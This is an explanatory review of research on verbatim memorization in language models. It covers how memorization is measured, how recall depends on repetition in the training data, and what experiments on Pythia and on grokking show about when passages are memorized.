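# Verbatim memorization in language models and its dependence on general capabilities over training

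## What counts as verbatim memorization, and how is it measured?

Verbatim memorization is the ability of a language model to output a long stretch of its training text word for word. A well-known example comes from The New York Times's December 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI. A 127-page exhibit showed GPT-4 reproducing substantial portions of the newspaper's articles when prompted with their opening sentences, according to a Stanford AI Lab post. Memorization matters for copyright and for privacy, since training text can contain personal details. It is also scientifically puzzling, because these models are trained to predict the next word and nobody designed them to store paragraphs.

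Researchers disagree about how models recall memorized text. The lookup view is that particular weights or mechanisms are dedicated to memorized text, so an engineer could remove a passage by disabling them and leave the rest of the model intact. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) looked for such components in a small model in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*. They found that memorization was spread over many layers, but that one component was especially involved. The rival view is that a model recalls a passage largely by predicting it as it would any text, guided by some stored information. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) defend this view in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* and conclude that removing memorized text without degrading the model will be very difficult. Testing either view requires a way to decide which passages a model has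 memorized, and the answer depends on the measure used.

### How a language model produces text

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt always yields the same output, apart from differences caused by rounding errors. Under sampling, it picks a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities.

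The probability of a whole continuation $y_1, \dots, y_\ell$ after a prompt $p$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$q(y \mid p) = \prod_{t=1}^{\ell} q(y_t \mid p, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Small differences in per-token probability compound quickly. If a model gives each of 32 tokens a probability of 0.99, the whole continuation has a probability of about 0.72. At 0.5 per token, the probability is about 2 in 10 billion. Greedy decoding reproduces a passage whenever the correct token ranks first at every position, even if its probability is only 0.4 and the runner-up has 0.3.

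Training adjusts the model's weights to lower its loss, which is the average of $-\log q$ over the training tokens, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, and perfect prediction would give a perplexity of 1. At each training step, the model processes a batch of text and an algorithm called the optimizer changes the weights slightly. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given step.

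The models discussed here are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each token position has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its results to this vector. A layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Stoehr and colleagues examined GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and found that one head in a low layer stood out.

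### Exact-match measures

The usual test splits a training passage into a prefix, which the tester gives to the model, and a continuation, which the model has to produce. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, use a definition from earlier work on data extraction: a string is k-extractable if it occurs in the training data and the model generates it when prompted with the k tokens that precede it. They add a graded measure, the memorization score:

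$$\text{score}(M, N) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(S_{M+i} = G_{M+i})$$

Here $S$ is the training passage, $G$ is the model's greedy output, $M$ is the prefix length and $N$ is the continuation length. $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the two tokens at a position match and 0 otherwise. In the paper's experiments, both lengths are 32 tokens, and a passage counts as memorized only if its score is 1.

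Their invented examples show how the score behaves. Each word and each full stop counts as one token, which makes ten tokens per continuation.

| Prefix | Continuation in the training text | Model's output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient name is | Jane Doe and she lives in the United States. | John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom. | 0.7 |
| The case defendant is | Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud | Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud | 1 |
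| The case defendant is | Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud | Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax | 0.3 |

The patient example scores 0.7 even though the output has the wrong first name, pronoun and country, which are nearly all the details specific to the patient. The seven matches are mostly grammar and stock phrasing, so a fairly high score can occur without memorization. In the last row, the output keeps much of the true wording, but the reordering and the extra word shift every later token out of position, so those tokens all count as errors.

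Stoehr and colleagues used longer passages, with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation, and counted correct tokens only up to the first mismatch. The patient example scores 0 by that count because its first token is wrong. Both methods identify the same passages as fully memorized, but they score partial recall differently. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), an exact greedy match is still the most common criterion in research and in technical reports on new models, where it is often called discoverable extraction. Other definitions have confusingly similar names. In the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a string is k-eidetically memorized if some prompt elicits it and it appears in at most k training examples, whereas the k in k-extractability is the number of prompt tokens.

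Some evidence supports setting the cut-off at a perfect score. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues expected higher scores to become roughly exponentially rarer, as they would if a model had a constant chance of getting each further token right. For the largest models, they instead found a large spike at exactly 1. Stoehr and colleagues saw a similar division in GPT-Neo. Of 13,450 paragraphs, the model reproduced all 50 tokens for 442 and at most 10 tokens for 12,422. The other 586 fell in between.

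### Pythia and the Pile

Most of the evidence on how memorization develops comes from Pythia, a suite of models released by the research group EleutherAI (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., *Pythia*, 2023). The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million parameters (adjustable weights) in 6 layers to 12 billion in 36 layers. The training text is the Pile, a public collection of English text and code drawn from 22 datasets. The group trained each size twice, once on the original Pile and once on a version without near-duplicate documents.

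Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, and the whole run used about 300 billion tokens, or 146 million sequences. The original Pile is slightly larger, so the standard models were not trained on all of it. The deduplicated version holds only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it made about one and a half passes over it. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at early steps from 1 to 512, and one after every thousand steps.

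These properties make Pythia unusually well suited to studying memorization. Because the training data are public, researchers can confirm that an output is training text and count how often it occurs. All models received the same sequences in the same published order, so researchers can identify the step at which a passage first appeared and test a checkpoint from just before it. Models of different sizes have also had identical exposure to the passage. Researchers can continue training from a checkpoint on altered data, which makes controlled experiments practical. When Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues compared the alternatives in 2023, the GPT-Neo models had slightly different training data from one another, some BLOOM models had only three intermediate checkpoints, and Cerebras-GPT had none. However, the largest Pythia model is small by current standards, and findings may not carry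 over to much larger ones.

Even with everything public, testing all the text would have taken too much compute. Running a model over its training data takes about a third as much compute as training it, and the group wanted to test seven checkpoints per model. They tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, about 3% of the text. By this measure, the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized 1.62% of sequences, or roughly 2.4 million. This count can miss memorized passages that occur later in a sequence.

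### When a match is not memorization

A model can also reproduce a training passage word for word because the passage is easy to predict. The Stanford AI Lab gives an example from Pythia 6.9B. Prompted with part of a list of medical abbreviations, the model correctly continued with the full names of two liver enzymes. This sequence occurs only once in the Pile, and it meets the definition of extractability. But a checkpoint saved before the model had trained on the sequence produced the same text.

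Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, built a definition around this problem. Counterfactual memorization compares how well models predict a passage when it was in their training data with how well they predict it when it was not:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(A(S), x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(A(S), x)]$$

$A(S)$ is the model trained on a random subset $S$ of the data, and $M$ is its accuracy on passage $x$, the share of tokens it ranks first when given the true preceding text. To estimate the difference, the group trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of a dataset, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. One news item in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. Template articles about stock options, which differ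 only in company names and figures, scored below 0.04, because the models could learn nearly all of each article's text from the others.

Extractability and counterfactual memorization can therefore disagree about the same text. A licence notice that occurs ten thousand times is easily extractable, but deleting one copy from the training data has almost no effect, so its counterfactual memorization is near zero. Extractability measures what the model will output, which matters to a rights holder. Counterfactual memorization measures what one document contributed, which is closer to what a theory of storage has to explain. Measuring it directly can require training hundreds of copies of a model, which is impractical with billions of parameters. Researchers instead approximate it by using an earlier checkpoint for comparison or, as Huang and colleagues did, by continuing to train two copies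 of a model, one with an inserted passage and one without.

Testing a model on text from after its training cutoff is an easier check. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, another model with a public training corpus, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its cutoff. With 50-token prefixes and 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The later entries implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only false positive had a near-copy in the training data. Pythia's 32-token window falls between these continuation lengths, so its share of false positives presumably does too.

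Code is more repetitive than prose, so even a long match may not show memorization. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-32B completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost verbatim, while a reference model used as the counterfactual completed 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions met the stricter condition that OLMo-3-32B matched them and the reference model did not.

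### What an exact match leaves out

Exact matching can also understate how much a model recalls, particularly partway through training. One wrong token out of 32 makes a passage count as not memorized, although its memorization score only falls to 0.97. If a model ranked the right token first 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would recite only about half of such passages in full. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues thought k-extractability was well grounded in privacy concerns but suggested that the memorization score might be more natural for studying how memorization develops.

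Sequences that once passed the strict test can also fail when it is repeated. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) retested samples from the public list of sequences that each Pythia model had memorized, and around 10–20% of the sampled sequences failed. The mismatches affected only a small fraction of tokens, and the group attributed them to small numerical differences between their hardware and software and the original setup. When two candidate tokens have almost equal probabilities, a rounding error can swap their order, and greedy decoding then continues from the wrong token. The samples were small (64 memorized sequences per model) and excluded code, so the rate for the full list could be different. Researchers who disable part of a network without first rerunning the test could mistake these failures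 for an effect of the intervention.

Exact matching misses near copies. It counts a passage as new text if it differs from its source only by a spelling error, or by "&" in place of "and", though any reader would recognise it. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) proposed counting approximate memorization as well. They label a continuation as memorized if its BLEU score against the true text exceeds 0.75. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, rates how many short runs of words two texts share. With this definition, they found up to twice as many memorized passages as with exact matching. They chose the threshold by inspecting examples and warned that it may both overcount and undercount, since a human judge might not accept every case as a copy.

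The largest gap is between measures based on what a model recites and measures based on the probabilities it assigns to text. Cooper and colleagues measured the probability that Llama 3.1 70B assigns to each 50-token stretch of *The Da Vinci Code*, given the 50 tokens before it. They compared these with probabilities for a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training cutoff. After removing the newer book's quotations from older works, they found that stretches covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* had a higher probability than anything in the newer book, which they take as evidence of memorization. But many of those probabilities are tiny, and stretches covering only 12.3% of the novel would be likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A model may therefore store a good deal of information about a passage it fails to recite, so that failure alone does not show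 that an intervention has removed the passage.

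## How often must a model see a passage before it can recite it?

The more copies of a passage the training data contain, the more likely a model is to recite it. In an early systematic study, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured this using GPT-Neo models trained on the Pile. A random sample of the Pile would have contained almost no heavily repeated text, so they sorted passages into bands by number of copies, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 passages of each length tested from each band. They gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it reproduced those 50 exactly.

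Extraction was rare for passages with only a few copies and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000. The group also gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web pages, to check that the results did not simply reflect how predictable the text was. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and those it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

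However, the number of copies does not reliably predict whether a model will memorize a particular passage. T5 models, which learn to fill in deleted tokens, memorized passages with 138–158 copies more often than passages with 159–196, apparently because the 138–158 group consisted mainly of whitespace. GPT-Neo 6B failed to recite some passages with thousands of copies, often because it got an unimportant character wrong. The kind of text also affects how often it is copied. Licence notices, for example, are both frequently repeated and formulaic, so we cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of wording by counting copies.

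### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to separate these influences by sorting memorized passages into three categories. The researchers used the public list of sequences memorized by the deduplicated Pythia models, with the usual 32-token prefix and continuation. Deduplication had not removed passages that recur in otherwise different documents. For each sequence, the researchers counted how often the 32-token continuation occurred in the Pile and checked for two simple patterns, a short repeating unit and a regularly increasing series of numbers.

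| Category | Rule | Example (copies) | Memorized by Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | More than five copies | A court opinion on summary judgment (86) | 1,566,369 (83.7%) |
| Reconstruction | Five or fewer copies, with a repeating or increasing pattern | The numbers from 181 to 202 in order (2) | 55,114 (2.9%) |
| Recollection | Five or fewer copies, without such a pattern | Bible verses about entering by the narrow door (4) | 249,733 (13.3%) |

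These percentages are calculated from the paper's counts, which do not match the percentages it prints for the 12B model (84.56%, 4.10% and 11.34%). Prashanth and colleagues describe a sudden rise in reconstruction near the end of training, from 3.0% to 4.1% of memorized sequences, and suggest that the model had learned to generalize more complex templates. But according to the counts, reconstruction's share fell slightly, so the rise is probably a calculation error. Recollection's share still grows with model size after the correction, and was only 4.5% of what the 70M model had memorized.

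The group chose the cut-off of five by comparing the perplexities of memorized and unmemorized passages at each number of copies. The difference peaked at six copies and almost vanished for heavily repeated text. A passage's predictability therefore helps to show whether a model has memorized it if the passage is rare, but not if it is common. Using a cut-off of 1 or 10 instead generally didn't improve predictions of memorization. Five is thus a convenient dividing line, and there is no reason to think that the sixth copy has a special effect.

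The group also fitted a separate statistical model to each category. Extra copies raised the chance of memorization among recollection candidates, but made hardly any difference for passages with more than five copies. This seems to contradict Carlini and colleagues, whose curve kept rising to about 900 copies. The conflict may come from the statistical model, in which each additional copy has the same effect. Some passages have many thousands of copies (one list of Java method names has 18,963), so the step from 10 copies to 100 is tiny on that scale. Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000 passages in every band, which makes their curve the better evidence for the range between 6 and 900.

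### Inserting passages into training

Huang, Yang and Potts avoided the problem of non-random copies by choosing the passages themselves and inserting them into Pythia's training data. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take a saved checkpoint and approximate the state of its optimizer. The optimizer keeps running averages of recent gradients, which are the directions in which each batch pushes the weights. A fresh optimizer has no such history, so the first few batches would change the weights too much. The group therefore trained an earlier checkpoint on a million examples with a fresh optimizer, then kept the optimizer's state and used it with the checkpoint under study.
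2. Continue training the checkpoint on Pythia's original data. The result is the control model.
3. Continue training a second copy of the checkpoint on the same data, but replace an example with a chosen passage at regular intervals. The result is the treatment model.
4. Compare the two models to estimate the effect of the inserted passages.

The inserted text had to be new to Pythia, so the group collected 100 passages of 256 tokens, all published after the Pile's cutoff at the end of 2020. They came from Wikipedia, BBC News, academic papers, quotations from novels and code in recently released programming languages. The group searched the Pile and confirmed that no passage shared more than 50 consecutive characters with it. They also made a second version of each passage by shuffling its tokens, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys nearly all the structure.

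To measure recall, Huang and colleagues defined a passage's verbatim memorization length as the largest number of tokens the model reproduces correctly from any one prompt before its first error. They prompt the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens in the passage and let it generate 64 tokens greedily each time. They leave out any prompt that already contains the first eight tokens of its own continuation, since the model could copy them.

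This measure is generous because it counts only the best result from the several hundred prompts that a 256-token passage yields. Even a model that had never seen the passage would usually get a few tokens right on at least one prompt, so a short memorization length is weak evidence of memory.

The experiments were also smaller than real pretraining. To fit training onto a single GPU, the group used 256-token examples instead of Pythia's 2,048-token ones, and batches of 128 or 40 examples instead of 1,024. Comparisons between control and treatment models are still fair because both used the same settings, but the number of exposures needed for recall may differ in a full-sized run.

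### Can a model recite a passage after one exposure?

The group first looked at what Pythia 6.9B had memorized in its ordinary training. They took 2,500 memorized sequences, selected 16 tokens of recited text from each and counted how often those tokens occurred in a sample of about 10 million training sequences. For 94% of the memorized sequences, the selected tokens occurred at least once per 5 million training sequences, or about 29 times over the whole run of 146 million. The median rate was about 9 per million, or roughly 1,300 occurrences over the run.

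The remaining 6%, about 150 sequences, were candidates for recall from very few exposures. The group sorted them by hand and found four types:

| Type | Share | How the model could produce the text | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | The wording is standard, and the prompt usually supplies the variable part | Code for reading and setting a named property |
| Variation | 21% | The text differs from a common passage only in spacing, punctuation or wording | Psalm verses with a particular style of numbering |
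| Induction | 17% | The text continues an ordered or repeating series | Rows of increasing numbers |
| Composition | 8% | A rule in the prompt combines frequent parts | HIV drug combinations followed by their abbreviations |

Some of these passages appeared more often than was counted, because searching for an exact string misses variants. For others, as in the Stanford AI Lab's liver-enzyme example, an earlier checkpoint could already generate the passage or a close variant. Huang and colleagues conclude that memorization from a single exposure is probably an illusion.

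To test single exposure directly, they then took the 2.8B and 6.9B models at step 80,000, put one new passage in the first batch and trained for 200 steps, measuring recall every 10 steps. They repeated this with 16 passages and their shuffled versions, at batch sizes of 8, 32 and 128. Recall peaked between 25 and 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the optimizer's running averages kept applying the passage's gradient in later steps. Larger batches gave much shorter memorization lengths, since each passage contributed a smaller part of the update. At a batch size of 128, the 6.9B model peaked at 12 ± 3.7 tokens for ordinary passages. Shuffled passages reached about 5 tokens regardless of batch or model size.

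Nearly every setting in this test favored memorization. The optimizer was fresh this time, so the batch containing the passage had an unusually large effect, and the learning rate was about twice Pythia's real one. The inserted passage also filled an entire 224-token example and made up 1/128 of the tokens in its batch, compared with about 1/9,400 in a real Pythia batch. If the models could recite only about 12 tokens under these conditions, a new passage of ordinary prose is very unlikely to become 32-token extractable after one appearance in pretraining.

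This result is an average over 16 passages at one checkpoint, so it could hide an occasional success. Larger models may also need fewer exposures. The passages were chosen for being unlike anything in the Pile, and a model might need only one exposure to learn a passage that it could already predict except for a few tokens.

### Are recollected passages near-copies or rare memories?

Prashanth and colleagues found about 250,000 sequences that Pythia 12B could recite although their continuations had five or fewer exact copies in the training data and no simple pattern. These cases, which they call recollection, seem to show that a model can recite a passage it has rarely seen, but the model may have seen far more related text than the number of exact copies suggests.

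Prashanth and colleagues found that about 16% of the sequences Pythia 6.9B memorized had five or fewer copies, while Huang and colleagues found that only 6% had fewer than roughly 29. A likely reason for the gap is that Prashanth and colleagues matched 32 tokens when counting copies and Huang and colleagues matched 16. A changed comma or verse number breaks a 32-token match but can leave a 16-token stretch intact. The groups also sampled and prompted the model differently, so matching length may not explain the whole gap, but we would expect a gap like this if many apparently rare passages contain common text.

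The published examples of recollection support this reading. The natural-language examples are mostly legal or biblical. One, which has five exact copies, is a court's explanation of a much-cited federal statute. The code examples include functions that differ only in their number, and a table of processor instructions labelled with increasing codes. Prashanth and colleagues acknowledge that recollected code consists largely of templates that their two pattern checks missed. Huang and colleagues would probably have classed most of these examples as templates, variations or induction.

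Prashanth and colleagues considered whether copies missed by token counts explained recollection. The same string can be split into tokens in more than one way, so a rare token sequence might encode a common text. If so, passages with more near matches in the Pile should be easier to memorize, but the correlation was neutral or negative. They suggest that the model memorizes the small differences between versions, such as the wording of a translation or the numbering of a legal text.

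This check does not rule out a large contribution from near-copies, because they could supply most of a passage's wording and still make an exact match less likely. The model learns the shared wording from every version, but where the versions differ, it also learns different continuations. Carlini and colleagues found signs of this effect. For passages with 100 copies, 32.6% of the model's outputs occurred somewhere in the Pile, but only 15.8% matched the continuation being tested.

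The two explanations are also compatible, since a model could learn most of a Bible verse from common translations and a few distinctive words from a rare one. Earlier checkpoints sometimes produced only a close variant of the passage, which fits this account because the model could have learned the remaining details from the rare copy. A stricter test would run the earlier checkpoint on every recollected sequence and count how many tokens changed after the model saw the passage. The hand-sorted sample is too small to rule out true rare memories. All of the roughly 150 sequences fitted one of the four types, but a sample of that size could miss a type that made up 1% or 2% of rare passages.

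In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured the redundancy of each prefix from the entropy of its tokens. Entropy is low when a few tokens keep recurring and high when most tokens differ. About 79% of the memorized Pythia passages had low redundancy, so internal repetition cannot explain most memorization. But the measure ignores how many copies of a passage exist. A well-known Bible verse also has low redundancy, so the result cannot distinguish memorized passages that have near-copies in the training data from those that are rare. The study is also weak evidence because it counts a passage as memorized if the output contains more than half of its adjacent token pairs, which is far looser than an exact match. In addition, its abstract concludes that more redundant text is more memorable, which is hard to reconcile with the 79% figure.

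### How recall grows with the number of copies

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch, randomly assigning each test passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. The 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages inserted four times than on passages it had never seen, but exact recitation differed only from 16 copies. For three sets of test questions, including each question once in the training data was enough to raise accuracy.

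The same insertions had less effect when Wei and colleagues spread them over 500 billion tokens. How often a passage recurs therefore matters as well as the total number of copies, partly because a model can forget a passage it stops seeing. Sixteen copies in 100 billion tokens is about one every 6 billion tokens. Of the sequences Pythia 6.9B memorized, 94% appeared at least once per 5 million sequences, or once every 10 billion tokens. The models and measures differ, but both results suggest that exact recall becomes common enough to detect when a passage repeats roughly every few billion tokens.

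The way training presents the copies also changes the curve. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compared two 3-billion-parameter models trained on about 103 billion tokens. One was trained on all text from left to right, as Pythia was. The other was trained partly by filling in the middle of a passage given the text on both sides, a common method for models that complete code. Both saw excerpts from Project Gutenberg books between 1 and 128 times. The researchers then gave each model 100 tokens and counted the next 32 as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% probability of producing them exactly.

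With the left-to-right model, extraction rose quickly at first and then leveled off, much like the logarithmic curve of Carlini and colleagues. With the fill-in-the-middle model, extraction rose more slowly at first but grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies. The two models did almost equally well on general benchmarks, so a difference in ability probably doesn't explain the different curves. von Arx and Dieudonné suggest that the cause is the form of the copies. The left-to-right model was trained on the same sequence each time, whereas the fill-in-the-middle training split each copy at new random points. The linear trend covers only 1 to 128 copies and is no reason to expect linear growth in Pythia.

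Recall was much rarer in this experiment than natural copy counts would suggest. The left-to-right model could produce 3,279 of the tested stretches. Even if all of them had come from excerpts with 128 copies, the extraction rate for those excerpts would have been only 12%. Carlini and colleagues extracted 53.6% of passages with 100 copies from a GPT-Neo model of similar size, although they required 50 correct tokens and greedy decoding. Part of the gap may come from where the tests started, since the Gutenberg models recalled the opening of an excerpt much better than later parts. The researchers also removed near-duplicates and chose the least predictable section of each book. Text that recurs naturally a hundred times in the Pile usually has near-duplicates too and wasn't selected for being hard to predict, so its copy count probably understates how much help the model had in learning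 it.

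## When in training are passages memorized, and does general ability come first?

Experiments on small arithmetic tasks suggest that a neural network memorizes its training examples first and learns a general rule later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to complete tables of operations such as division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers return to 0 after 96. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn everything about the numbers from the table. It trained on half of the table and could answer almost all of that half correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it barely improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to answer nearly everything correctly. The group called this late improvement grokking.

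### How a general rule replaces memorized answers

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network of this kind learns. Theirs had one layer and learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. By the end of training, it represented each number as a rotation around a circle and added two numbers by combining their rotations. For inputs $a$ and $b$, its score for a candidate answer $c$ was approximately

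$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

The sum covers only five values of $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each wave. Every cosine peaks when $c$ is the right answer, while for other candidates the waves tend to cancel. This formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores.

To find out when the rule formed, the group removed these five waves from the network's output at successive points in training and measured the loss on the training pairs. The removal should raise the loss sharply if the network relies on the rule, but hardly at all if it relies on memorized answers, which do not depend on a few particular waves. By this measure, the network did nothing but memorize for the first 1,400 epochs, or passes over the training data. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the rule gradually took over on the training pairs, although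 the loss on new pairs stayed flat. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the memorized answers faded and the loss on new pairs suddenly fell.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and so favors solutions that need only small weights. Once the network has learned the rule, the memorized answers are redundant and use extra weight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes a similar theory in which a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete, and the one that uses weight more efficiently wins. This theory correctly predicted that a network can also "ungrok", or fall back from the general rule to memorized answers.

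The delay between memorizing and generalizing depends heavily on the set-up. It shrank when Power and colleagues used larger training sets, and with enough data Nanda and colleagues found no gap between the losses on training and new pairs. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images and language and eliminated it on arithmetic. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), a transformer learning addition modulo 113 had nearly perfect training accuracy around step 800 and answered every test question correctly by step 1,939. Pythia's training is closer to the conditions without a delay. Nanda and colleagues' network went through its few thousand examples 40,000 times, while Pythia went through hundreds of billions of tokens once or one and a half times.

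### Why text is different from arithmetic

A model that learns the rule for addition no longer needs memorized sums, but no rule of English determines the wording of a particular news article. Even a model with a perfect grasp of grammar and journalistic style can only narrow down the next word. Suppose this general knowledge gives each correct token a probability of one half. The model can then lower its loss on the passage only by storing something specific to it, and weight decay cannot replace that with a general solution that uses smaller weights. We should therefore not expect the memorized wording to disappear when the model learns to generalize, although it could disappear for other reasons.

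In a parallel case from the arithmetic experiments, Power and colleagues' network never learned to generalize one operation, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, even when it trained on 95% of the table. It had effectively just memorized the answers, and it kept them. Some text does follow a rule, such as a list of consecutive numbers, and a model that has learned to count could stop relying on a stored copy of it. An exact-match test would not detect this change because the output would be the same.

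Language models also differ from the arithmetic network at the start of training. The network's rule was of little use on new pairs until it was nearly complete, but even crude statistics help to predict text. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) review research on training in *Position* and cite evidence that a language model's predictions first follow the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs, then of triples. A model must therefore learn some general facts about language before it can recite anything long, but it is unclear how much more it has to learn first.

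### Larger models memorize faster

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, carried out an early study of memorization during language-model training. They trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters on two datasets, WikiText-103, which has 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text, and a much larger corpus of about 39 billion tokens. They counted a token as memorized if the model ranked it first when given the true text before it:

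$$M(f) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{(s,y) \in C} \mathbf{1}\left(\arg\max f(s) = y\right)$$

Here $C$ is the set of all positions in the training text, $s$ is the text before a position, $y$ is the token that follows it, and $f(s)$ is the model's list of scores for every possible next token. This measure also counts tokens that any competent model would guess, because, unlike counterfactual memorization, it does not compare the model with models not trained on the text.

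Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer passes over WikiText-103 to reach 90% accuracy, even when models of different sizes had the same learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the weights. An accuracy of 90% must include a lot of memorization, because no model predicts new Wikipedia articles nearly that well. Lower accuracies are harder to interpret. All the models reached 40% within the first few passes, and much of that could be general ability.

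The problem is worse for the larger corpus. Repeated passes over it were impractical, so the group measured accuracy on each batch as the model trained on it. Larger models again reached each level of accuracy in fewer steps, but most of the text in a batch would have been new to the model, so the result may mainly show that larger models learn to predict English faster.

The group defined overfitting as starting at the first epoch in which perplexity on held-out text rose. By that point in the study, larger models generally had higher accuracy on the training text than smaller ones. They were thus memorizing while still getting better at predicting text they had not seen, which does not fit a strict sequence of memorizing first and generalizing later. Some of that accuracy came from general ability, so the experiment does not show how much the models had memorized.

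Model size had a less consistent effect on masked language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides. On WikiText-103, smaller masked models were faster to reach accuracies up to about 60–70%, above which larger models were faster. Pythia predicts text from left to right, so the more consistent result for left-to-right models is the relevant one here.

### Which words does a model learn first?

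Tirumala and colleagues also labeled each token in WikiText-103 with its part of speech and followed a 355-million-parameter model through training. The model learned nouns, proper nouns and numerals noticeably faster than verbs and adjectives. They suggest that names and numbers work like an identifier for a passage, since a combination of them may occur in only one document.

They tested this idea by placing a unique document number in front of every training example, and a 125-million-parameter model then memorized the text faster. Part of the gain came from adding the new numbers to the model's vocabulary, which made the model larger, but using them as labels gave a further improvement. A unique label can therefore help a model memorize, but the experiment does not show that nouns and numerals in ordinary text have the same effect. Their early advantage may also arise because Wikipedia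 articles repeat the names of their subjects, which the model can often copy from earlier in the article.

The model also predicted the right part of speech before it predicted the exact word. An exact match counted as a correct part of speech too, so accuracy on parts of speech could never be lower than accuracy on exact words. The result therefore doesn't show that the model learns grammar before wording.

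### When Pythia's memorized passages became predictable

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues studied timing more directly by choosing passages that Pythia had memorized by the end of training and testing earlier checkpoints on them. For each of six models from 160M to 6.9B, all trained on the deduplicated Pile, they sampled four groups of 32 sequences. Two groups were memorized, one of recited sequences (more than five copies) and one of recollected sequences (five or fewer). The other two were controls with the same ranges of copies, which the final model could not extract.

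A filter removed code, repeated substrings and text with many digits or capital letters, so most of what remained was ordinary English. At each checkpoint, the group measured the loss on every sequence, the share of its 32 continuation tokens that the model ranked first, and whether the model could produce all 32. They also broke down the changes in loss by layer and by source, mainly to study forgetting.

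The table gives the main results for Pythia 1B, which was trained for 143,000 steps. The last column is calculated from the size of the deduplicated Pile, assuming that the copies of a passage occur at random points in the data.

| Step | Share of training | Result | Chance that a passage with five copies has appeared at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.2% | Loss on recited passages separates from controls | 1% |
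| 1,000 | 0.7% | Loss on recollected passages separates from controls | 5% |
| 10,000 | 7% | Model ranks over 80% of memorized passages' tokens first | 41% |
| About 71,500 | 50% | Almost half of memorized passages are fully extractable | Over 99% |

Full extraction lags far behind token accuracy, as we would expect, since a single wrong token prevents it. It would be useful to know which tokens the model still got wrong. If they were names and numbers, the model might have known the common wording of a passage long before it learned the details.

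### How much of the early progress is memorization?

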